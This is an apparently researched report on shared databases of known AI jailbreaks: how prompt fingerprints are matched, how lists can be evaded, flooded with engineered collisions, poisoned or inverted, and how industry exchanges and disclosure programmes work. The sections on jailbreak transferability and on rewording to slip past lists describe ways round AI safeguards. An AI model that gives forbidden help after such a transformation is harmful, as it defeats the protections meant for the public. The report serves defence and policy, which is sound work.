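# Shared databases of known jailbreaks: how well they resist evasion, collisions and poisoning

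## What is a shared list of fingerprints, and how can it fail?

A shared list of fingerprints is a database that lets several organisations recognise an item that only one of them has found. Each entry holds a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a text or an image, and labels that describe the item. Online platforms have long kept such lists for images of child sexual abuse and for terrorist content. AI companies could keep one for jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already exchanged "jailbreak repositories", according to the Forum's *Progress Update* on information sharing.

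A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its safeguards should refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it in its glossary as a direct attack, because the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for somebody else. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, describe a jailbreak as a transformation $T$. The attacker turns a harmful request $P$ that the model would refuse into a new prompt $T(P)$, and succeeds if the model's answer fulfils $P$. They leave $T(P)$ out when scoring an attack, because the disguise may obscure what the attacker wanted. A list of known jailbreak prompts contains only disguised prompts like $T(P)$, and the attacker can choose another $T$.

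### Why one jailbreak turns up at several companies

Many jailbreaks work on models their inventors never tried, which researchers call transferability. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this by developing a prompt on an open model, which anyone can download and study, and then trying it on a closed commercial one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared every pair of models. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. The paper still describes transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

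Attacks also transfer mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected attacks on 13 models in a public competition and reran 2,679 of the successful ones. The 44 that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. These were indirect injections, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition that included direct attacks, reports the same pattern. If it holds for jailbreaks generally, the company with the best defenses contributes the most useful entries to a shared list and benefits least from it.

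Attackers also have a financial reason to move between companies, or "shop around", as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put it in *AI Security Leaderboard*, because some models cost less to jailbreak than others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it costs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. It cost about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

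It is less clear how much word-for-word repetition this produces. Xu and colleagues observe that jailbreaks built on human-guided strategies tend to recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts that used the same underlying mechanisms. A list that recognises only exact wording would mostly catch people who copy an old jailbreak without rewording it.

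### The path of one entry

Suppose staff at one company find a prompt that reliably gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon. They compute the prompt's fingerprint, label it with the type of harm and the date, and submit it to the shared list. A second company computes the same kind of fingerprint for each prompt its users send and compares it with every entry on the list. If it finds a match, it can block the request, pass it to a human reviewer, or report the account.

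The older image lists work this way. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes four parties: the platform that scans, the user, a trusted body that curates the list, and the police, who may receive reports. The platform has to trust the entries. It receives codes without the images behind them, and the function that makes the codes can't be reversed, so nobody at the platform can confirm that an entry matches its label. The paper also stresses that a list can recognise only known material, whichever fingerprint it uses.

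For AI models, an entry may describe either a prompt or a harmful output. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the mechanism of an attack from the harm it produces, because one mechanism can lead to many harms and different mechanisms can lead to the same one. A prompt entry captures one wording of a mechanism, and a company can check prompts against it before the model answers. An output entry captures the harm however it was produced, but a company can use it only after the model has produced some text.

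Exact matching is nearly useless for outputs, because a language model generates a new answer each time, whereas an abuse image circulates as copies of one file. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to every prompt because a single answer was too unreliable a guide. Prompts are more like images, since people copy and paste them, but a typical jailbreak is a template wrapped around a request, and the request changes with each use.

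A shared list would be one of several layers of defense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. Many of these filters are classifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a text is harmful, even if they have never seen it before.

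### Four kinds of fingerprint

A *cryptographic hash* changes completely when any part of the input changes, even by a single added space, so it finds only exact copies. Accidental matches are so unlikely that a company can ignore them. Dziemian and colleagues used MD5, an old hash of this type, to remove identical submissions from their competition data.

A *perceptual hash* stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits an image. Hashing software typically shrinks the image, discards colour and fine detail, and converts measurements of the remaining coarse features into a fixed number of bits. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) gives the lengths of three well-known examples as 1,152 bits for PhotoDNA, 256 for PDQ and 96 for NeuralHash. These hashes describe how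 an image looks, so they have no direct use for plain text.

A *fuzzy text hash* does a similar job for text. MinHash breaks a text into short overlapping pieces and keeps a small sample of them, chosen so that the share of matches between two samples approximates the overlap between the full sets. SimHash sets each bit of a single code by majority vote across all the pieces, so texts that share most pieces get codes that differ in few bits. TLSH builds its code from counts of short byte patterns and requires a minimum input length.

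All of these work well after small edits to a long text but poorly after rewording. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" contains five pairs of neighbouring words. If "sat" is changed to "lay", the two sentences share three of their seven distinct pairs, an overlap of 43%. In a 300-word prompt with no repeated pairs, the same one-word change would leave an overlap of almost 99%. "A feline rested on the rug" means much the same thing as the original sentence, but the two share only one of their nine distinct pairs.

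An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The embeddings of "cat" and "feline" can be close, and with a multilingual model, those of a text and its translation may be too. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares each incoming prompt with stored embeddings of known attacks. On the larger of the small open models tested, roughly 25–30% of the attack prompts still succeeded. The drawback of matching by meaning is that it is imprecise. A question about how a famous jailbreak works may lie close to the jailbreak itself.

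### Distance and the matching threshold

For codes made of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two codes differ. For codes $x$ and $y$ of $k$ bits each,

$$d(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |x_i - y_i|.$$

Embeddings consist of ordinary numbers, and the usual measure for them is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists $a$ and $b$ and ignores their lengths:

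$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

The matching threshold is the greatest distance between two fingerprints that still counts as a match. Suppose a listed item has the 8-bit code 10110010, and a user sends an edited copy with the code 10110110. The codes differ in one position, so the copy matches at any threshold of 1 or more. A user might also send a more heavily edited copy, or an unrelated harmless item.

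| Item | Code | Distance from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | 10110010 | 0 |
| Light edit | 10110110 | 1 |
| Heavier edit | 10010111 | 3 |
| Unrelated, harmless | 00110001 | 3 |

At a threshold of 2, the system catches the light edit but misses the heavier one. At a threshold of 3, it catches both edits but also flags the harmless item. Codes this short make it hard to separate unrelated items. Of the 256 possible codes, 9 lie within distance 1 of the entry, 37 within distance 2 and 93 within distance 3, so a random item would match more than a third of the time at a threshold of 3.

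Longer codes leave more room between edited copies of an image and different images. Madden and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, note that many normal edits change less than 10% of the bits in an image's code, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. In a 256-bit code, those limits are roughly 25 and 77 bits, and a threshold between them separates most copies from different images when no one is trying to fool the system.

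Choosing the cut-off for embeddings takes more judgement. Both competition studies used the same embedding model to group near-identical attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.8, while the earlier study required 0.9.

### Rare attacks among a billion prompts

Even a low false-match rate can produce far more false matches than real ones, because listed attacks make up such a small share of the traffic. The numbers in the following example are invented.

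A company handles a billion prompts a day. Among them are 400 repeats of listed jailbreaks, and the system catches 300. It also wrongly matches one harmless prompt in a million, which comes to 1,000 a day. Of the 1,300 matches, then, 300 are real:

$$\frac{300}{300 + 1{,}000} \approx 23\%.$$

Fewer than one in four alarms is correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 108 hours a day, or about 14 full-time reviewers.

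Suppose the company loosens the threshold and catches all 400 repeats, but false matches rise to ten in a million. It now gets 10,400 alarms a day, and under 4% of them are real. For each of the 100 extra repeats it catches, it gets 90 more false alarms, and the review team has to grow to more than a hundred people.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system does after a match. Wrongly refusing a thousand prompts in a billion is a small nuisance, but wrongly reporting a thousand users a day would be a scandal. Each new entry also adds a small chance of a false match, so a list that grows tenfold produces roughly ten times as many unless someone tightens the threshold. False matches are also unevenly distributed. If an app puts the same opening text in front of every request and that text resembles an entry, the system may flag all of the app's users at once.

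### When somebody wants the list to fail

So far the errors have been accidents. An adversary can cause them on purpose, and the published attacks fall under four headings.

*Evasion* means changing a listed item so that it still works but no longer matches the listed fingerprint. A reworded jailbreak still works if it gets the model to give the forbidden answer.

An *engineered collision* is a different, possibly harmless item that someone has deliberately made to match a listed one. The attacker may want to get an innocent person's message blocked or reported, or to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

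*Poisoning* means adding false or crafted entries to a shared list, or corrupting the data used to train its matching system. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for interference with a model during training. The wider sense is necessary for shared lists because anyone allowed to add entries can do harm without affecting a model's training.

*Inversion* means recovering part of the original item from its fingerprint. Someone with access to the fingerprints on a list of jailbreaks could use inversion to recover some of the attacks the list is meant to stop.

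How hard each attack is depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the matching system, while a black-box attacker can only send items in and observe the answers. Twenning and colleagues point out that scanning on users' devices exposes the fingerprint function and the list to attack, while a company that scans on its own servers can keep both largely out of attackers' reach.

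Human review limits the harm from engineered collisions, because a reviewer can see that a matched item is harmless and dismiss it, though this takes the hours of work calculated above. Review doesn't help against evasion, because an item that evades the list never reaches a reviewer.

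## Do AI companies already share known jailbreaks?

AI companies already share known jailbreaks, but no public account describes them checking live prompts against a common set of fingerprints. The publicly documented exchanges carry whole prompts, written reports and detection rules. Six large American developers also exchange material privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Outside researchers who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to send them, and several groups want a central office that would pass each finding to every company it affects.

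### The private exchange between developers

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in models and safeguards (which include jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and model capabilities that could do great harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement is limited to national security and public safety, particularly advanced cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak that only gets a model to write insults would presumably not qualify.

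Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged briefings on findings that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic. Members can now exchange confidential material. By February 2026 they had shared "jailbreak repositories", which sound like whole collections. The Forum has not said whether these contain complete prompts, descriptions of methods or something else.

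In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including spotting attacks, training models to behave more safely, testing models and strengthening safeguards. Checking users' prompts against a shared list would fit several of these purposes, as would training a classifier on the shared prompts.

If the repositories contain full prompts, the members have little need for a common fingerprint. Each company can compute whatever fingerprints its own system uses, and change them later without asking the others. Platforms that fight child abuse images exchange fingerprints instead, because sharing the images would be a crime.

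The Frontier Model Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks members have shared through the exchange, who verifies them, how quickly they reach the other companies, whether anyone turns them into fingerprints, or how often a shared entry matches a user's prompt. It reports that members improved their safeguards as a result of the exchange, but not which safeguards or by how much. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no progress update later than February's. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask the companies to use the exchange heavily and to publish how much they use it. There are good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but publishing a yearly count of matches would help an attacker very little.

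The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other developers of leading models. Sharing only among members leaves out SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose Grok 4.5 FAR.AI's testers broke cheaply. But admitting more companies also gives more people the chance to leak an entry or submit a bad one.

The law also makes members cautious. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional committee, Frontier Model Forum director Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Meserole also asked when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. The Forum adds in its May brief that companies will hold back if telling each other about a flaw could oblige them to tell a regulator as well.

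### Feeds for companies that use AI models

A bank or shop that builds a chatbot on someone else's model isn't a member of the Forum, but it can subscribe to a feed of known attacks, much as companies have long subscribed to lists of malicious files and websites.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, offers such a feed through 0DIN, its security programme for generative AI. The entries come from 0DIN's own researchers and from outsiders who submit flaws to its bug bounty, which pays for reports. Each entry in the *Jailbreak Feed* lists the affected models and their makers, the type of technique, a severity rating, and sample prompts with the answers they produced. It also records how reliably the attack works and how much the result depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Free users can see summaries and download ready-made tests, but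 only paying teams get the prompts and answers.

To help subscribers recognise an attack in live traffic, 0DIN also writes what it calls signatures. Each signature combines keyword tests, which look for particular words, semantic tests, which compare the meaning of a prompt with a stored description, and tests in which a language model judges the prompt. Keyword tests need almost no compute, while the judgement requires a call to a model, so a company with heavy traffic would want the lighter tests to rule out most prompts first. 0DIN describes the signatures but does not give their rate of false alarms.

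Subscribers also use the feed to test their own systems before someone else attacks them. In June 2026, 0DIN made the feed available in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing AI systems. A month earlier, it had released a collection of its public disclosures on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A jailbreak is useful for testing even if its exact wording never recurs, because a company can run it once, see whether it works on its model, and fix the weakness.

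PromptIntel is a more open exchange. Its creator, the security researcher Thomas Roccia, borrowed the idea of an "indicator of compromise" from older security work. This is a trace of an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a criminal's server, that defenders share so others can look for it. Roccia proposed treating prompts the same way and called them "indicators of prompt compromise". They come in four categories: attempts to manipulate a model, abuse of its legitimate functions, suspicious patterns in prompts, and abnormal outputs.

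A PromptIntel record contains the full prompt, its author, a severity rating and any known links to malware or criminal groups. David Greenwood of dogesec, a threat-intelligence software company, describes one record whose prompt is a plain request for malicious code. It isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here, because it includes nothing to get round a refusal. The record links the prompt to six malicious files. The severity is listed as medium in the record but high in the attached detection rule. The record had 95 views but no ratings from other users. One record isn't enough to judge the whole collection, but it shows that an entry can circulate before anyone else has assessed it.

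| Exchange | What members or users get | Who submits | Who checks | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "Jailbreak repositories", form not public | Six member companies | Not public | The same six companies |
| 0DIN | Report, prompts, answers, test scores, signature | Its own researchers and bug-bounty hunters | 0DIN | Summaries free, prompts for paying teams |
| PromptIntel | Full prompt, labels, sometimes a detection rule | Individual contributors | Other users, through ratings | Users of the platform and connected security software |

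### Why an exact prompt makes a weak indicator

Security teams exchange findings in STIX, a standard format that their software can read. STIX had no way to represent a prompt, so Greenwood built one. According to dogesec, the first design stored the text of the prompt in one record and an analyst's assessment of it, including the suspected intent and a confidence score, in another, called the indicator. Analysts could then revise their assessment without changing the record of the prompt. The indicator also contained a pattern for software to search for, which in this design was the exact wording of the prompt.

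Greenwood soon abandoned that part of the design because even a trivial change to the prompt defeats an exact match. dogesec also objects that the danger of a prompt depends on the system that receives it. A request for a list of customers achieves nothing in a chatbot with no access to customer data, but it may cause a serious leak in one connected to the sales database. A shared entry contains the prompt but no information about the system, so the objection would apply to a better fingerprint as well.

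Greenwood's second design replaces the exact wording with a rule written in NOVA, a language that Roccia created for describing hostile prompts. Like a 0DIN signature, a NOVA rule can combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement. Its author joins these tests with "and" and "or", and sets a threshold for those that return a score. According to dogesec, such rules still work after an attacker rewords a prompt. That depends on how the tests are joined, because a rule that requires a keyword won't match a prompt without it, however close the meaning. The argument against exact matching is convincing without measurements, but the claim that NOVA rules still work after rewording needs them, and dogesec supplies none.

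Exact-text matching is still used, partly because software can generate the indicators automatically, whereas somebody has to write a rule. Filigran, another maker of threat-intelligence software, offers a connector that imports PromptIntel's records. For every prompt, the connector creates an indicator that matches the exact text, and it adds a NOVA rule only if the record has one. It also computes a score for each entry from the stated severity and the community's ratings, so other users' opinions affect how much weight a subscriber's software gives it.

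### A proposal to share incidents

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participants in the exchange would disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and keep detailed records of what went wrong. They would share information within fixed periods, for example 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

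SAFE would collect reports of failures and treat a jailbreak mainly as one cause among several. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to the confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. Reviewers would examine everything involved in an incident, including the model, its safeguards and the people operating it, and then recommend improvements. They might also publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to reuse. Those rules could closely resemble 0DIN's signatures, but the proposal is a draft open for comment, and nobody has yet built a catalogue under it.

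### What keeps outside researchers from reporting

All these exchanges depend on somebody handing over the jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that the companies make this needlessly hard. Both have found serious jailbreaks and are partly describing their own frustrations.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, but these only let people complain about a particular answer, not explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for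 a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a single report could protect a company against many prompts that nobody has listed, though this protection would come more from a trained classifier than from a list.

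Non-disclosure agreements are another obstacle. To report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be admitted to OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, outputs and findings. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The first company could pass the warning on through the Forum, but under the March 2025 agreement the warning would reach only the other five members.

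Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, since a jailbreak published before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm, but they object to secrecy without an end date. Security researchers traditionally waited a few months for a fix before publishing, and could privately tell others who were affected in the meantime. Anthropic has moved in this direction for cyber jailbreaks. Days after its Claude Fable 5 model launched, the US government reportedly suspended access to it over such a jailbreak, and Anthropic then set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks in that model. Anyone may submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may also tell other companies about it. The programme doesn't pay for submissions or cover jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction.

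Companies also grade the severity of the jailbreaks that researchers send them, often by criteria they don't publish. One company may rate a jailbreak critical while another rates it minor, and each has a reason to understate its own failures, because developers like to advertise how well their models survive testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive for ignoring reports altogether. If a company has acknowledged a danger in writing, people harmed by it may later use the record to prove negligence. They show that this incentive exists, but not that it explains why any particular report went unanswered. Outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a report deliberately or was too busy to answer it.

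### Proposals for a clearinghouse

The idea of a central office for flaw reports predates the current complaints. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre, Appel and their colleagues (2025) observed that researchers who found a flaw often told only one developer, leaving the others exposed, or told nobody. They proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected.

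Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how such a clearinghouse would work. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from users and researchers whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each one by a common standard, and specialists would confirm that the model's answers were dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the finding secret for a limited period while the companies fixed it. Afterwards the submitter could publish the finding, and would receive credit and a payment funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks turn up, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them. No such statistics are available for the Forum's exchange.

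The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. A software company can usually correct the faulty code, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness open to a reworded version. A clearinghouse would have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, and a company that had only added the exact prompt to a blocklist would benefit from a loose standard.

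Meserole, the Forum's director, instead argued in testimony to Congress for strengthening existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting a new body. That is probably true for the six members. But the Forum's channel exists for sharing between companies, so strengthening it would do little for an outside researcher with a jailbreak that works on eight companies' models.

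Some of the tools needed for sharing now exist. In July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, a free system that prepares one flaw report for many recipients. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires as few as six pieces of information and accepts up to 30. It uses the answers to suggest recipients and produces a file that other software can read. The team also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different details and sorted harms into incompatible categories, which would also make their records hard to merge into one list.

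At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Reports to anyone else still had to be sent by hand. FLARE-AI solves the problem of where to send reports, but it leaves the grading to the recipient, so companies still judge their own flaws.

### Choosing which jailbreaks to list

An exchange that accepted every jailbreak would soon have too many entries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. Each entry adds false matches, so the people who run a list need a way to decide which jailbreaks are worth including.

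In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz reported that it had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

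A jailbreak's level can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anyone using the scale to run a shared list would therefore have to rescore old entries periodically, and could delete those that no longer mattered.

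Two features of the scale fit a shared list less well. First, it gives public jailbreaks the highest score for availability and secret ones the lowest. That makes sense for a list that finds copies, since people can only copy what they have seen, but a secret jailbreak gets the lowest score even if other companies urgently need to test their models against it. Second, the scale has no separate score for the number of companies affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique works against, and considers how easily an attacker could reuse it for other topics. The number of vendors is more useful for deciding what to share, because if a jailbreak works on only one company's model, the others don't need to block it.

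The Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Like Anthropic's draft, it takes account of what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use. If the members adopt it, all six companies should mean roughly the same thing by a "severe" jailbreak. But a company that scores its own jailbreaks would still have a reason to score them low, which could keep them off the list.

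## How do the shared lists of abuse images and terrorist content work?

The organisations that run the older lists of abuse images and terrorist content have already had to decide who may add an entry, who checks it, and what a company does when something matches an entry. They usually call the fingerprints "hashes".

Two of the lists belong to non-profit organisations that fight child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected abuse in the United States, shares more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), in Britain, had 54 subscribers to its list in 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*.

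Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, pool fingerprints of terrorist material. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic joined in 2025 but isn't among the 23 companies and services that have connected or are connecting to the list. StopNCII lets adults list their own intimate pictures so that platforms can block them. Its list reached two million images around the end of 2025, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, runs Lantern, which shares "signals" about child exploitation. These include fingerprints, web addresses and account details, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

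| List | Size | Who adds entries | Check before listing | After a match | How errors come off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Over 12.1 million fingerprints | NCMEC's analysts | At least three reviews | US platforms must report known abuse material | NCMEC removes them, as after an outside audit |
| IWF | 3,224,085 fingerprints | IWF's assessors | Human grading and a quality team | Company blocks or removes the file | Internal re-review |
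| GIFCT | About 2.4 million fingerprints | Member companies and GIFCT | Shared criteria | Company decides under its own rules | Members comment, contributors delete |
| StopNCII | About 2 million fingerprints | Adults, for their own pictures | Nobody sees the picture | Platform removes it if it breaks its rules | Platform can reject a bad match |
| Lantern | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 | Enrolled companies | Contributor's manual review | Company must investigate before acting | Members comment, contributors delete |

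These sizes are hard to compare, because one item can have several fingerprints. GIFCT's 2.4 million fingerprints cover about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, an average of nearly six each. This is partly because the database accepts both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, and probably also because people edit videos and upload them again. Almost 120,000 fingerprints carry the label for one killing in Udaipur, India, whose perpetrators released a video, while only three carry the label for an attack on a bank in Louisville. If a popular jailbreak spread in as many versions as the Udaipur video, it could take up a large part of a list and add to the false matches.

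A list is useful only if the same items keep reappearing, as abuse images do. In 2025, platforms sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

### What it takes to add an entry

NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list. They labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and matching software now recognises those files when platforms report them again, which leaves the analysts more time for new material. Companies contribute as well. Google makes fingerprints of new abuse material it finds and adds them to NCMEC's database, according to its *Transparency Report*.

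At the IWF, an assessor grades each picture by severity and a separate team checks the grading. The assessors handled 514,831 images and videos in 2025. About 62% were new, and assessors reviewed the rest to check quality or add details. Some pictures, such as close-ups or photographs of older teenagers who could be adults, are hard to judge on their own. For these, the IWF relies on a British police database that can confirm who the victim is and how old they were.

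GIFCT has less control over what it lists. GIFCT (2025) explained in its previous annual report that it doesn't store its members' content, so the company that contributes an entry has to judge whether the entry fits the common criteria. Under GIFCT's (2022) rules, material listed for the behaviour it shows must be produced by a non-governmental group with a hate-based ideology and carry a recognisable sign of that group, such as a logo or slogan. Footage that attackers film of their own violence can be listed through a separate process once GIFCT's board formally declares an incident.

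Lantern puts more effort into vetting contributors. A company must sign a legal agreement and show that it has trained staff who can investigate signals. It must review each signal by hand before uploading it, and attach at least one label from a common set. Fifteen companies contributed in 2025. The programme doesn't admit charities, researchers, police or governments, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

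StopNCII does no checking at this stage. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that the user's phone or computer makes the fingerprint and the picture never leaves the device. This spares people from showing an intimate picture to a stranger. It also means that nobody can confirm what the picture shows before its fingerprint goes on the list, so someone could add a false entry.

### What a company does after a match

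American law doesn't require platforms to use any of these lists. Shehan (2026), a senior NCMEC official, told the US Senate that platforms must report abuse material they know about, but needn't search for it or remove it after reporting it. A company that doesn't search therefore has less to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, while 78 receive its list.

In Britain, codes of practice under the Online Safety Act now require services to match uploads against known abuse material, according to the IWF, while the European Union only permits it. In July 2026 the EU announced that it would restore, until April 2028, an exemption from its privacy rules that lets platforms look for such material, except in certain end-to-end encrypted messages, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

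In the procedure GIFCT describes, a platform that finds a match on GIFCT's list sends the item to a human reviewer, who confirms the match and applies the platform's own rules. The match doesn't trigger any action automatically. StopNCII's partners likewise remove a picture only if it breaks their policy on intimate images. StopNCII has no effect on sites that haven't joined, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out.

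Lantern also forbids automatic enforcement, and few members could do it anyway. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, only five had connected their own software to the database. Another 22 used it through a web interface, and four had not yet gained access. The web interface suits an investigator following up a suspicious account, but a company couldn't use it to check a billion prompts a day.

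The Tech Coalition reports that Lantern's signals led to action in 2025 against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. It calls these minimum figures, because companies report results voluntarily and only 26 did. The totals can't show how often signals were wrong, because they leave out investigations that found nothing.

Matching also requires both sides to use the same kind of fingerprint, but video platforms such as Google and Meta each have their own system. To address this, the Tech Coalition worked with both companies, NCMEC and the child-safety organisation Thorn on a project that had fingerprinted more than 784,000 known abuse videos by the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. A fingerprint in one format generally can't be converted into another, so somebody has to keep the original videos. A jailbreak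 list that stored only fingerprints would have the same conversion problem.

### The audit of NCMEC's list

In 2023 NCMEC invited companies to bid to check its list. It chose Concentrix, which moderates content for large businesses and did the work for free, according to NCMEC's *helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. Concentrix (2024) describes the audit as the first of its kind for any list of abuse images.

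Instead of taking a sample, nine moderators went through all 538,922 unique images and videos on the list. Each file received two independent reviews against the federal legal definition. The moderators raised exceptions to 59 files, or 0.011%, which is about one in 9,100:

| Finding | Files |
|---|---|
| Didn't meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that didn't meet the definition | 5 |
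| Damaged video that wouldn't play | 2 |
| Impossible to tell whether the person was a child | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five working days.

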